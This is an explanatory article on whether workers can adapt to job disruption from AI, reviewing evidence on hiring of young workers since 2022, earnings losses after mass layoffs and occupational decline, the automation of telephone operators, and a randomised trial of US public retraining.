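# Can individuals adapt to rapid job disruption caused by AI?

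## What does it mean for a worker to adapt?

Job displacement is the loss of a job because an employer cuts the work or closes the workplace, rather than because of anything the worker did. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly after recessions, factory closures and surges of imports. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, has raised the subject again for programmers, translators, clerks and others whose work long seemed hard to automate. The usual advice to these workers is to adapt by learning something new, staying flexible and looking for work elsewhere. Whether they can do so, how fast, and what they lose in the process are empirical questions, and most of the strong evidence comes from earlier shocks rather than AI.

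### Four kinds of disruption

Talk of AI "taking jobs" runs together four events that ask different things of a worker.

A job's tasks can change while the job survives. A translator who used to write first drafts now corrects a machine's, for the same employer and perhaps for the same pay. In such cases, adapting means learning on the job. In CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), Tahsin Mehdi, an economist at Canada's national statistics agency, said that AI is without doubt redefining jobs but "may not be eliminating entire jobs right now".

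Losing a job is harsher, because a displaced worker loses pay at once and can no longer use knowledge that was valuable only to the old employer. Job losses are also harder to trace to AI than headlines suggest. According to DG Trésor, the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but employers sometimes cite AI to hide other reasons.

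An occupation can shrink without any dismissals if employers stop replacing people who leave. The remaining workers may notice nothing for years, but if they later lose their jobs, they may find few similar ones. A worker whose firm fails while the occupation is thriving has a much easier problem, because a similar job may be open nearby.

Disruption also affects people who are never hired into the affected jobs. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer in 2021 may now apply for programming jobs and end up working in a shop. This graduate doesn't appear in layoff statistics, gets no severance pay, and has no former wage against which to measure the loss.

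Researchers often use AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, to guess where these events will happen. A high exposure score does not forecast job loss, because it is compatible with both of the opposing effects that DG Trésor describes: AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, and it can raise demand for workers by making them more productive.

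### What a person can do, and how to tell whether it worked

Searching for a similar job takes the least time and money, and it works well as long as employers still want the same skills. Changing occupation gives a worker more jobs to apply for. How difficult the change is depends on skill transferability, meaning how closely the skills used in one occupation match those used in others. When the match is poor, the worker is likely to experience occupational downgrading, which means taking a job that pays less and uses fewer of their skills. Retraining can help avoid this, but it takes time and involves fees and lost pay. A worker can also move to a place with more openings, which is hard for anyone with a mortgage, a working partner or a parent to care for. Savings give workers more time to pursue any of these options. Some people leave work altogether because they retire early, care for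 relatives full-time or become ill.

Judging whether a worker has adapted takes several measures. Time to a new job is easy to count, but by that measure an accountant who takes the first warehouse job offered has recovered quickly. Pay is more informative when compared with the right benchmark, which is usually what similar workers who kept their jobs earn. The gap between the two is called the earnings loss. Hours matter too, because twenty hours a week at a decent hourly wage is still a large cut in income for someone who worked full time. So does health, because a person can regain their old salary and still be less healthy than before they lost the job. For all these measures, an average taken only over people who found work leaves out everyone who gave up looking.

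### Why a comparison group is necessary

Suppose a worker earned $50,000 before a layoff and earns $48,000 three years later, while similar workers who kept their jobs now earn $54,000. The displaced worker's loss is $6,000, which includes the $2,000 drop in pay and $4,000 in missed raises.

Retraining, by contrast, tends to look more effective than it is. People often enrol at a low point, and many of them would have found work anyway. They may also be more determined or have more money than those who don't enrol. So a rise in pay after a course does not show that the course caused it. Nobody can observe what the same person would have earned without the course, so researchers use a comparison group to estimate it.

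A randomised trial creates the comparison group by lottery. If 2,000 people apply for 1,000 places allocated by chance, winners and losers will have roughly the same mix of ages, skills and motivation. Researchers can then credit the programme with any later difference in pay that is too large to be luck.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to lose their jobs, so much of the research on displacement relies on quasi-experiments, which compare groups separated by an accident of rules or timing. For example, a study might compare workers at a plant that closed with workers at a similar plant that stayed open, or people who applied for training before the funding ran out with people who applied after. These comparisons are only as reliable as the argument that the two groups were otherwise alike.

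A common version is called difference-in-differences. The researcher subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change over the same period in the group of interest. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) did this for unemployment among recent US graduates. They used two comparison groups, older graduates, who are not new to the labour market, and young people without a degree, who would mostly not be competing for graduate jobs. The subtraction removes the effect of a slow economy if it hurts all three groups equally, but if it hurts newcomers more, some of its effect remains and can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

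### A worked example

An example shows why it matters how we measure adaptation. Suppose a worker earning $50,000 a year loses their job, is unemployed for six months, then finds a job that pays 15% less and stays 15% behind until ten years after the loss. The 15% is a round number, but not extreme by the standards of past layoffs. The worker loses $25,000 while unemployed and, after returning to work, another $7,500 a year for nine and a half years, or $71,250. The total loss, without discounting, is $96,250.

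Now halve each problem in turn.

| Case | Lost while jobless | Lost to lower pay | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' search, 15% gap | $25,000 | $71,250 | $96,250 | – |
| Three months' search, 15% gap | $12,500 | $73,125 | $85,625 | $10,625 |
| Six months' search, 7.5% gap | $25,000 | $35,625 | $60,625 | $35,625 |

Halving the search time saves about $10,600, while halving the pay gap saves about $35,600, so the pay in the next job matters more than finding it quickly.

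This result is fairly robust. Discounting future pay at 5% a year lowers the gain from the smaller pay gap to about $28,000 and hardly changes the gain from the shorter search. Unemployment benefits would strengthen the result by replacing some of the income lost during the jobless months. The result would reverse only if the pay gap closed by itself within about three years of starting the new job.

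The two goals can also conflict. If the same worker waited nine months for a better job and found one with the 7.5% gap, the total loss would be about $72,200, roughly $24,000 less than if they took the worse job at six months. But the worker would need enough savings to cover nine months of living costs, and a longer search may not produce a better offer.

### What AI has done to employment by late 2026

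Most studies measure changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a common approach, which combines AI exposure scores for each occupation with employment records to see whether the exposed occupations have fared worse.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied employment using records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

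Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Separations, which include quits and layoffs, fell among young workers, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. A wave of AI layoffs would have produced the opposite. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

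French figures look similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Permanent contracts also ended less often, with the rate falling 23% and 6% respectively. Fewer departures mean fewer posts to fill, which helps explain how hiring could drop so far while total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

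In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study from late October 2026, covered by CityNews, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or raised separations. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily substitute for people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs did drop, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Mehdi suspects that firms hired too many people during the pandemic.

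Fairlie and Wu also found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. Nor had graduates' unemployment risen significantly relative to either comparison group. Including people who want a job but do not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

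This contradicts the payroll study less than it seems to. A graduate who cannot find a software job and works in a hotel instead is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed work offset most of the decline in more exposed work for 22-to-25-year-olds, whose total employment fell by only 1.9%. Some young people may therefore already be adapting by taking less exposed jobs, though employment counts cannot show whether they earn as much as they would have in the exposed ones.

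The main effect found so far is that fewer young workers are being hired into jobs exposed to AI. Most of the older research follows people who lost a job, so it applies less directly to them. It will be more relevant if AI begins to displace many established workers.

Researchers disagree about how much of even this is due to AI. Job postings in the most exposed US occupations peaked in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, so part of the later decline could be the delayed result of a hiring freeze unrelated to AI. Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research arguing that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people, and Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking unemployment in 2026 to how easily an occupation can be done remotely.

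Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations and present their results as descriptive rather than causal. In their occupation-level comparison, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only to about 15 points, while adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces it to about 9. Adjusting for both, along with sensitivity to interest rates, leaves a gap of 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

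That is a serious weakness, though the education adjustment is open to dispute. AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are largest where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to assist them. Interest rates alone don't easily explain either fact.

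What a 23-year-old with a computing degree should do depends on the disputed cause of the shortage of junior jobs. If companies are hiring less because they overhired during the pandemic, it makes sense to wait a year or two and apply again. If AI now does the work that juniors were hired to do, waiting uses up savings, and it is better to look for another way into the field or a different occupation.

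## How well have workers recovered from job loss?

Most people who lose a steady job in a mass layoff find work again, but on average their pay stays below that of similar workers for a decade or more. People whose occupations shrank gradually have lost much less. The effects of AI could resemble either case, depending on whether employers dismiss established workers or stop replacing those who leave.

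### What a mass layoff costs

Much of the research on mass layoffs builds on a study of Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, when the west of the state had double-digit unemployment. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) used unemployment-insurance records to follow people's quarterly pay from 1974 to 1986. It compared 9,568 workers who left their employer between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in the sample had worked for the same employer since at least 1974.

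The records do not include workers' reasons for leaving, so Jacobson and colleagues looked separately at workers who left firms whose employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. Few people leave a shrinking firm because they did their job badly. Six years later, these workers earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, or 25% of their old pay. The gap barely narrowed after the third year.

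Workers' pay also began to fall about three years before the layoff, as temporary layoffs became more common. By the last quarter before they left, it was $1,000 below its expected level. Using the final year before the layoff as the baseline would have missed nearly half of the loss.

People who left healthier firms recovered within three to five years. But an unknown number of them quit for something better, so their recovery is weak evidence of how well someone laid off individually from a healthier firm would recover.

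The 25% figure also leaves out the worst cases. Jacobson and colleagues included only workers with some pay in every calendar year, which excluded the roughly one-fifth of long-serving workers who left their jobs and never appeared on a Pennsylvania payroll again. Some of them had retired, moved away or started a business, but others were out of work.

Pennsylvania's slump explains only part of the result. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the average loss would have been 30% smaller if the whole state's labour market had been as strong as Philadelphia's. Losses also varied widely by industry. Five years after losing their jobs, workers from primary metals were losing $11,200 a year and those from finance and services $2,530. Median pay in the sample before the layoffs was about $23,000. Office workers exposed to AI may fare more like the finance and services group, although those industries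 were growing and hiring in the 1980s.

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure earnings losses after job loss across the whole United States. Their main results cover men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. Over 20 years, with losses discounted at 5% a year, the average man lost the equivalent of 1.7 years of his previous earnings, or about 12% of what he would otherwise have earned. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, that is roughly $85,000. Women lost the equivalent of 1.5 years of earnings.

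The cost depended heavily on the state of the economy when the layoff happened:

| US unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss in years of previous earnings | Loss as a share of expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.1 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.6 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.6 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.1 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.8 | 19.8% |

On average, men displaced in a recession earned 39% less than expected in the first year, compared with 25% less for men displaced in an expansion. Both groups then recovered at about the same pace, but neither had fully caught up ten to twenty years later. The recession group still earned 15 to 20% less than expected, and the expansion group about 10% less.

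### How far to trust these numbers

Von Wachter and two co-authors, whose estimates Davis and von Wachter build on, tested whether the losses arise because employers dismiss their weaker workers, whose pay would have stagnated anyway. They compared everybody at firms that had mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everybody at firms that did not. An employer's choice of whom to dismiss cannot affect that comparison, and the estimated losses were very similar.

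The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem. Jacobson and colleagues measured the loss against keeping the old job indefinitely, which few workers can count on. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) show in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* that requiring the comparison workers to stay with one employer throughout can double the estimated loss. If AI is shrinking the whole occupation of translation, a secure translating job is no longer a realistic alternative for a laid-off translator. Comparing the translator with someone who has such a job would attribute to the layoff losses that the translator faced anyway.

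Bertheau and colleagues avoided the problem by matching each displaced worker to a similar worker who might also later lose or leave a job for other reasons. They applied the same rules to seven European countries. One year after a mass layoff, earnings were down about 20% in Scandinavia and about twice that in southern Europe. After five years, the losses were about 10% in Denmark and Sweden and about 30% in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Austria was in between, and France was closer to the Scandinavian countries.

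Much of the difference came from people who had no job. Five years after the layoff, displaced workers in the three southern countries were 20 percentage points more likely to be out of work than their matches, compared with about 5 points in Denmark, Sweden and France. Many had left the labour market for good. Among those who did find work, the drop in daily pay was smallest in Denmark, at 4%, and largest in Spain, at 17%. A layoff can cost a worker three times as much in one country as in another, and personal effort is unlikely to explain a gap that size, but the comparison cannot isolate which laws or programmes help.

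Job loss can raise workers' risk of death as well as reduce their income. Davis and von Wachter cite research by Sullivan and von Wachter, which found that death rates among men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s rose by as much as 100% in the years just after the layoff and stayed above those of comparable men for two decades. If the difference were permanent, it would shorten a man's life by 1 to 1.5 years. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case because the Pennsylvania recession was so deep, but researchers have also found higher death rates after layoffs in Sweden and Norway, where welfare systems are generous.

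An average loss can hide very different outcomes. A 25% average could mean that everyone lost a quarter of their pay, or that half lost 50% and half recovered completely. Davis and von Wachter report that, among long-serving workers, the median loss was about as large as the mean and lasted longer, so a few very large losses cannot explain the average.

Still, these workers are a minority of the people who lose jobs. In 2011 American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, of these layoffs cause little financial harm. A laid-off waiter who starts at another restaurant two weeks later is included in that figure but not in the mass-layoff studies. Even after the 2008 financial crisis, outcomes varied widely. Of US workers who were displaced in 2007 to 2009 from jobs they had held for at least three years, only 49%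 had a job in January 2010. Among those who did, 36% earned at least a fifth less than before, while the rest had a smaller pay cut or none.

### Why pay stays low

Workers who lose their jobs lose far more than the time it takes to find a new one would explain. Davis and von Wachter compared actual losses with those in standard economic models of job search. Even a model in which people restart in worse-paid jobs and work their way up produced losses less than a quarter as large as the real ones. Workers lose something else of value along with the job, and economists have three main explanations for what it is.

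Workers who lose their jobs can end up earning less for three reasons. First, some firms pay everyone more than other firms would pay the same people, and a worker who leaves such a firm loses that premium. Second, a worker may be well matched to a particular job. An administrator who knows her company's odd billing system and which clients pay late is worth more there than anywhere else. Third, a worker's skills may have lost value in the wider market.

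These explanations call for different responses. Retraining addresses the loss directly only when the problem is skill. Someone whose old employer paid more than most needs to get into another well-paying firm, and a course may do little for them. Someone who has lost a job that suited them well may need to try several jobs before finding another good fit.

Research has not settled how much of displaced workers' losses comes from losing an employer that paid a premium and how much from losing a good match. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) found that lost employer premiums explained only 17% of earnings losses in its American data. About 70% of displaced workers moved to employers that paid the same or higher premiums, yet their hourly wages still fell substantially. The loss of good matches accounted for more than half of the fall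 in wages. By contrast, Bertheau and colleagues attribute about 35% of wage losses in Spain, and almost all of them in Portugal, to lost employer premiums. The explanation may differ between labour markets, and if it does, no single piece of advice would suit displaced workers everywhere.

The Pennsylvania study is a rougher test of how much skills matter. Factory workers who found a new job in the same narrow industry, where their skills should have carried over almost perfectly, were still earning 20% less than expected six years later. The gap was 18% for those who moved to a different manufacturing industry and 38% for those who left manufacturing. The people who got back into manufacturing may have been stronger candidates, so these figures may overstate the benefit of staying in the sector. But they suggest that continuing to use one's skills reduces the loss of earnings without preventing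 it.

### When the old occupation has moved on

Workers who lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to technology may still find that technology has changed the jobs available to them. Suppose a bookkeeper has kept a company's accounts the same way for fifteen years when the company goes bankrupt. Other firms are hiring bookkeepers, but they advertise for experience with software she has never used, and firms that need someone next month will prefer an applicant who already knows it. She can still handle invoices and spot errors, so she takes a lower-paid clerical job that uses those skills.

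In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) propose that new jobs in a laid-off worker's old occupation demand new skills, and that workers who lack them move to lower-paying occupations where their existing skills are still useful. Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. That figure is the share of lost earnings due to changes in the skills employers ask for, whatever caused the layoff, and not the share of layoffs caused by technology.

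To measure those changes, Braxton and Taska used the text of nearly all online job advertisements. They tracked how much each occupation's requirements for computer and software skills grew between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with the change in pay that displaced workers reported in a US government survey. Workers from the occupations that changed fastest lost the most pay. According to their plain-language summary of the paper, this result comes from workers who switched out of the most affected occupations.

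This mechanism pushes workers into lower-level occupations, and AI could set it off even if it directly causes few layoffs. An accountant who loses a job in an ordinary recession may find that accounting firms now want people who can supervise AI agents. However, the bookkeeper in the example could, at least in principle, learn the software and return to her occupation, because employers were still creating jobs in it. Evidence from advertisements that ask for new skills cannot show what happens when employers stop advertising. If AI does the bookkeeping, learning the new tools will help only the few people firms still need to oversee it.

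Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, studied technology's effect on all workers, including those who kept their jobs. They defined breakthrough patents as those that differed from earlier patents and resembled many later ones. They used language-processing software to compare the text of these patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks, and treated occupations with closer matches as more exposed. They followed individual workers' pay in US Social Security records from the early 1980s.

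When a worker's exposure rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large increase, their pay over the next five years was about 2% lower than it would otherwise have been. A college degree did not reduce the loss. Older workers lost more than younger ones, and the best-paid people in an occupation lost over 4%.

High earners and low earners seem to have lost pay for different reasons. Low earners lost pay mostly by leaving or losing jobs, and their losses were largest in manual and routine office work, which suggests that machines took over their tasks. The highest earners lost about the same amount across all kinds of work, and job loss explained only a modest part of it. Kogan and colleagues think these workers had built up expertise in one generation of technology, and that the next made some of it obsolete. They cite models of job loss by Huckfeldt and by Braxton and Taska that also attribute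 lost earnings to the loss of specialised skills.

In glass-blowing, for example, a machine for making glass in cylinders arrived in the early 1900s. By 1905, many hand workshops had closed and blowers' wages had fallen 40%. The new plants did need skilled workers, but to operate machines rather than blow glass.

*Technology and Labor Displacement*, a later paper by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, distinguishes technologies that save labour from those that make labour more productive. Labour-saving technology predicted lower pay and a higher risk of job loss for all workers. Technology that made labour more productive increased employment in the occupation, but it still predicted losses for existing workers who were older or highly paid. So even if AI "augments" an occupation, people already in it may be worse off. Employment can grow because firms hire newcomers who know the new tools,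 while experienced workers' earnings fall behind.

### What became of workers displaced by technology

In an April 2026 research note, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels singled out people who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking, which none of the studies above did. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their method and results. The economists used long-running US surveys that follow more than 20,000 people, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s, and identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most steeply in each decade since 1980.

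Workers displaced from those occupations took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their pay cut when they returned to work was over three percentage points larger. Over the ten years after the job loss, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. For example, if real earnings rose 20% over the decade for people who had never been displaced, they rose about 10% for workers displaced by technology.

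Mei and Rindels blame occupational downgrading. Many of the displaced took jobs that were more routine and involved less analysis and less dealing with people. These jobs carry a second danger, since firms have tended to cut routine work in downturns. When workers lost jobs to technology during a recession, the gap between their time unemployed and that of other displaced workers widened by about three weeks. Their risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force also rose by five percentage points each.

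Over the following decade, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other workers displaced by technology. They changed occupation more readily, and often moved up into analytical work that new technology complemented. Wages also grew about two percentage points more over the decade for people who took vocational or technical courses within three years of losing their job, although workers who choose to enrol may differ in other ways.

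Whether young workers recover best depends partly on how the loss is measured. In Davis and von Wachter's data, men who lost jobs in their twenties gave up the equivalent of 2.1 years of their previous earnings, more than the average for all men up to 50. But they had been earning little and had many raises ahead of them, so their loss as a share of expected earnings was below average, at 9.8%.

Young workers may not have the same advantage with AI. *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports another Goldman Sachs estimate, that the losses are falling hardest on young and entry-level workers. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since people can lose jobs often and still recover well. But young workers recovered in the past by moving into analytical jobs, and AI now does a good deal of analytical work. They also had experience from their lost jobs to take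 to the next employer, which a graduate who has never been hired lacks.

Direct evidence on workers displaced by AI is still thin. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, by Goldman's count, companies had explicitly attributed about 136,000 layoffs to AI in three years. That is under 2% of the layoffs in a single quarter of 2011. Few of these workers lost their jobs long enough ago for anyone to measure their recovery over five years.

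### When an occupation declines slowly

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied everyone who started out in a declining occupation, whether or not they were laid off. They used old and new editions of a US government careers handbook to find occupations in which employment had fallen by at least 25% since the mid-1980s. They then used Swedish records covering the entire population to identify people who worked in those occupations in 1985 and follow them until 2013.

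The comparison group was Swedes of the same age, sex, education, income and location whose occupations did not decline. The two groups also had similar scores for cognitive and non-cognitive skills, similar parents and similar earnings before 1985, so the declining occupations are unlikely to have attracted weaker workers.

From 1986 to 2013, people who started in declining occupations earned about 5% less in total than the comparison group. They earned about 2% less than people in similar occupations and industries. Edin and colleagues consider both figures upper limits on the true loss, because technology probably raised pay in the comparison group.

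This is a modest loss compared with that from a mass layoff. Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on helping people back to work could explain part of the contrast with the American studies. But mass layoffs lead to larger losses in Sweden too. Bertheau and colleagues found that Swedish workers' earnings were still about 10% lower five years after a mass layoff. Edin and colleagues also found modest average losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise.

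The Swedish results are also consistent with those from Goldman Sachs. Mei and Rindels followed only people who lost their jobs, whereas the averages in Edin and colleagues' study include many who never did. Some of the Swedish workers stayed in their occupation, some changed occupation while still employed, and some retired slightly early. Those who stayed may have benefited from the departures, which left fewer people competing for the remaining work.

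The speed of job loss matters because retirements can absorb more of a slow decline than a fast one. Suppose people in an occupation work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, so that 2.5% retire each year. If employment falls by a quarter over 30 years, it shrinks by about 1% a year, so retirements more than cover the decline and employers can keep hiring. If the same fall happens in five years, retirements cover only about half of it (12.5% of the jobs), even if employers hire no one. The rest has to come from layoffs or from people leaving for other work.

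Losses in Sweden were also uneven. People in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost 8 to 11% of their cumulative earnings. If the average loss was at most 5%, the other two-thirds lost no more than about 4% on average, and possibly nothing. Many of them must have recovered their losses fully or never had any.

The lowest-paid workers in Sweden's declining occupations lost most, so changing occupation must be difficult, and more so for weaker workers. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with typists who can become cashiers. If the change were easy for everyone, the best typists would lose most from the decline of typing, because they would give up a special talent and might make only ordinary cashiers. The worst typists would have little to give up. Weaker typists probably find the change harder partly because they take longer to persuade a new employer to hire them. They may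 also wait until they lose their jobs, and then have to search while unemployed. About a third of the employment lost to occupational decline was time spent unemployed, and just under a tenth was time spent retraining.

This seems to conflict with Kogan and colleagues' finding that the best-paid workers lose most. But the two studies cover different countries and periods, and they measure different things, since a new technology can make a top worker's expertise obsolete even in an occupation that isn't shrinking. AI could cause both kinds of loss in the same office. A senior analyst might keep her job but lose the extra pay she earned for knowing what others didn't, while a junior clerk is laid off, so it isn't safe to assume that either high or low pay protects workers.

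### The telephone operators and the women who came after them

In the early 1900s, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by hand at a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the US network, and most of the operators' jobs disappeared. Because the switches reached different cities in different years, economists can treat the change as a quasi-experiment, comparing women in cities that had just automated with women in cities that had not.

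*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines how automatic switching affected telephone operators and the young women who would have followed them into the job. It uses family-tree records to trace individual operators from one census to the next, which is otherwise hard when women changed their surname on marrying. Ten years after the switches arrived, women who had been operators at the time were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

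The next generation's overall employment did not fall, because growth in clerical jobs that needed moderate skills and in less skilled service jobs made up for the loss of operating jobs. Some of this work was in new categories.

The two outcomes are consistent because the two groups faced different choices. A 17-year-old in 1930 had never learned to run a switchboard, so she lost no skills, seniority or good match with an employer when the job disappeared. She had to learn some kind of work anyway, and could learn the skills that offices were hiring for. A 30-year-old operator had spent years learning skills that no other employer would pay for, and had to compete with beginners for entry-level jobs. Employment figures for a whole city or generation can therefore look healthy even if the workers directly affected never recover.

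The pattern with AI has so far been different. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the employment shortfall is among young workers rather than experienced ones. The young women of the 1930s give some grounds for hope, since newcomers can change direction more easily than anyone else. But those women depended on offices and services that were expanding, and a graduate shut out of programming today also needs some other occupation to be growing. Some of the jobs that replaced telephone operating were also less skilled, so finding work did not always mean finding work as good as the job that had vanished.

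Telephone operators' work was also automated slowly. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, examines why AT&T took nearly a century to automate a task as narrow as connecting calls. The company had built its system around operators and had to rework much of its business before automatic switches were useful. Even then, the switches paid for themselves only in larger markets, so they spread from place to place as the technology improved.

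Firms adopting AI face some of the same difficulty in reorganising work, but they do not have to wait until equipment is worth installing in each town. An AI model that can do a task in one office is available to thousands of others the same day. If employers reorganise quickly, the operators and the Swedish workers are not close precedents, because much of the adjustment in both cases happened over decades, as older workers left and younger ones chose other occupations.

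## Does public retraining raise displaced workers' earnings?

The United States has paid for retraining on a large scale since 1962, partly because new technology was already putting steelworkers and others out of work, but it is still unclear how much retraining raises displaced workers' pay. In the only randomised trial of the main US programme, offering people funded courses on top of a counsellor's help did not detectably raise their earnings. However, the offer led so few extra people to train that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Other studies suggest that short courses do little for displaced workers and that longer technical courses do more, though they take years to pay off.

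### The WIA trial

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA) funded three levels of help at public job centres. Anyone could use basic services, such as job listings and computers. People who still could not find work might get staff help, including skills assessments, workshops and one-to-one career counselling. Some could then get training, usually through a voucher worth $3,490 on average. WIA's 2014 successor, WIOA, kept much the same services.

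Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the results of a trial that the US Department of Labor launched in 2008. The evaluators drew 30 local areas at random from 487. Of these, 26 agreed to take part, and two replacements brought the total to 28. Random selection makes the results fairly representative of the ordinary programme, whereas many trials rely on sites that volunteer, which may be better run than most.

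Between November 2011 and April 2013, staff in the 28 areas randomly assigned 35,665 job seekers to three groups. About 88% could receive all services, including funded training. About 6% could receive staff help but no WIA-funded training, and another 6% could receive only basic services. The restrictions lasted 15 months, but anyone could still pay for a course themselves or find other funding for it. The trial excluded veterans, people whom employers had referred for on-the-job training, and workers in a separate programme for those who lose jobs to imports.

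The evaluators measured earnings with a survey and a national database of employers' wage reports. They surveyed a subset of participants, 4,777 of whom answered questions covering the 30 months after assignment. The database covered 33,773 participants for 36 months. Survey respondents can misremember their pay, and the wage reports omit self-employment and some other jobs.

| | Full offer | Staff help, no WIA-funded training | Basic services only |
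|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in any training within 30 months | 50% | 41% | 34% |
| Completed a training programme | 39% | 30% | 22% |
| Earned a credential from training | 29% | 24% | 15% |
| Average earnings over 30 months, survey | $39,528 | $43,211 | $36,079 |
| Average earnings over 36 months, wage reports | $46,509 | $47,960 | $44,664 |

Comparing the first two columns gives the effect of offering funded training on top of staff help. People with the full offer earned about $3,700 less in the survey and $1,450 less in the wage reports than people offered only staff help, but both differences could be due to chance. In the third year the full-offer group earned $149 more a quarter, which could also be due to chance. The full offer did not lead to jobs with higher hourly pay.

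Among people with the full offer who trained for a specific occupation, only 41% found work in that occupation. This figure is low even though the evaluators counted any job in the same broad occupational group as a match. Popular courses included truck driving, nursing assistance, medical coding and welding. About one trainee in five left a course without finishing it.

### How low take-up dilutes a trial

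The trial randomised the offer of training, and an offer can only change the earnings of people who respond to it. About 50% of the full-offer group enrolled in a course, but so did 41% of the people who could not get WIA funding for one. The offer added only nine trainees per hundred people.

Suppose the full-offer group had earned $100 more per person, and the whole difference came from the nine extra trainees in each hundred. Each of those trainees would have gained about $1,100 ($100 divided by 0.09). A large benefit to the people who trained because of the offer would therefore raise the group's average only slightly.

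The same arithmetic gives effects of training that are too large to believe, which shows how imprecise the results are. Dividing the $3,700 shortfall in the survey by 0.09 gives a loss of about $41,000 per extra trainee, nearly as much as the average person with staff help earned in the 30 months. A few months in a course could not plausibly have reduced their earnings that much. The $149 lead in the third year works out to a gain of about $1,650 a quarter per extra trainee, or about a third of the roughly $5,000 a quarter that people in the study were earning.

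If training raised each extra trainee's pay by 10%, a respectable return, the full-offer group's average earnings would rise by 0.9%, or about $50 a quarter. Mathematica Policy Research calculated that the training offer would repay its cost to society if it raised average earnings by $52 a quarter from the end of the survey until people retired at 67. The trial was not designed to detect an effect that small, so training could have come close to paying for itself without the evaluators being able to tell.

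Dividing by nine percentage points assumes that the offer affected only people who would not otherwise have trained. It may also have helped people who would have trained anyway, by paying for a better course or letting them start sooner. About 31% of the full-offer group used WIA money for training in the first 15 months. If the effect is spread across all of them, the effect per person is about three times the earnings difference between the groups, the multiple the evaluators suggest. This smaller multiple makes the estimate more precise, but the trial still cannot rule out a modest gain.

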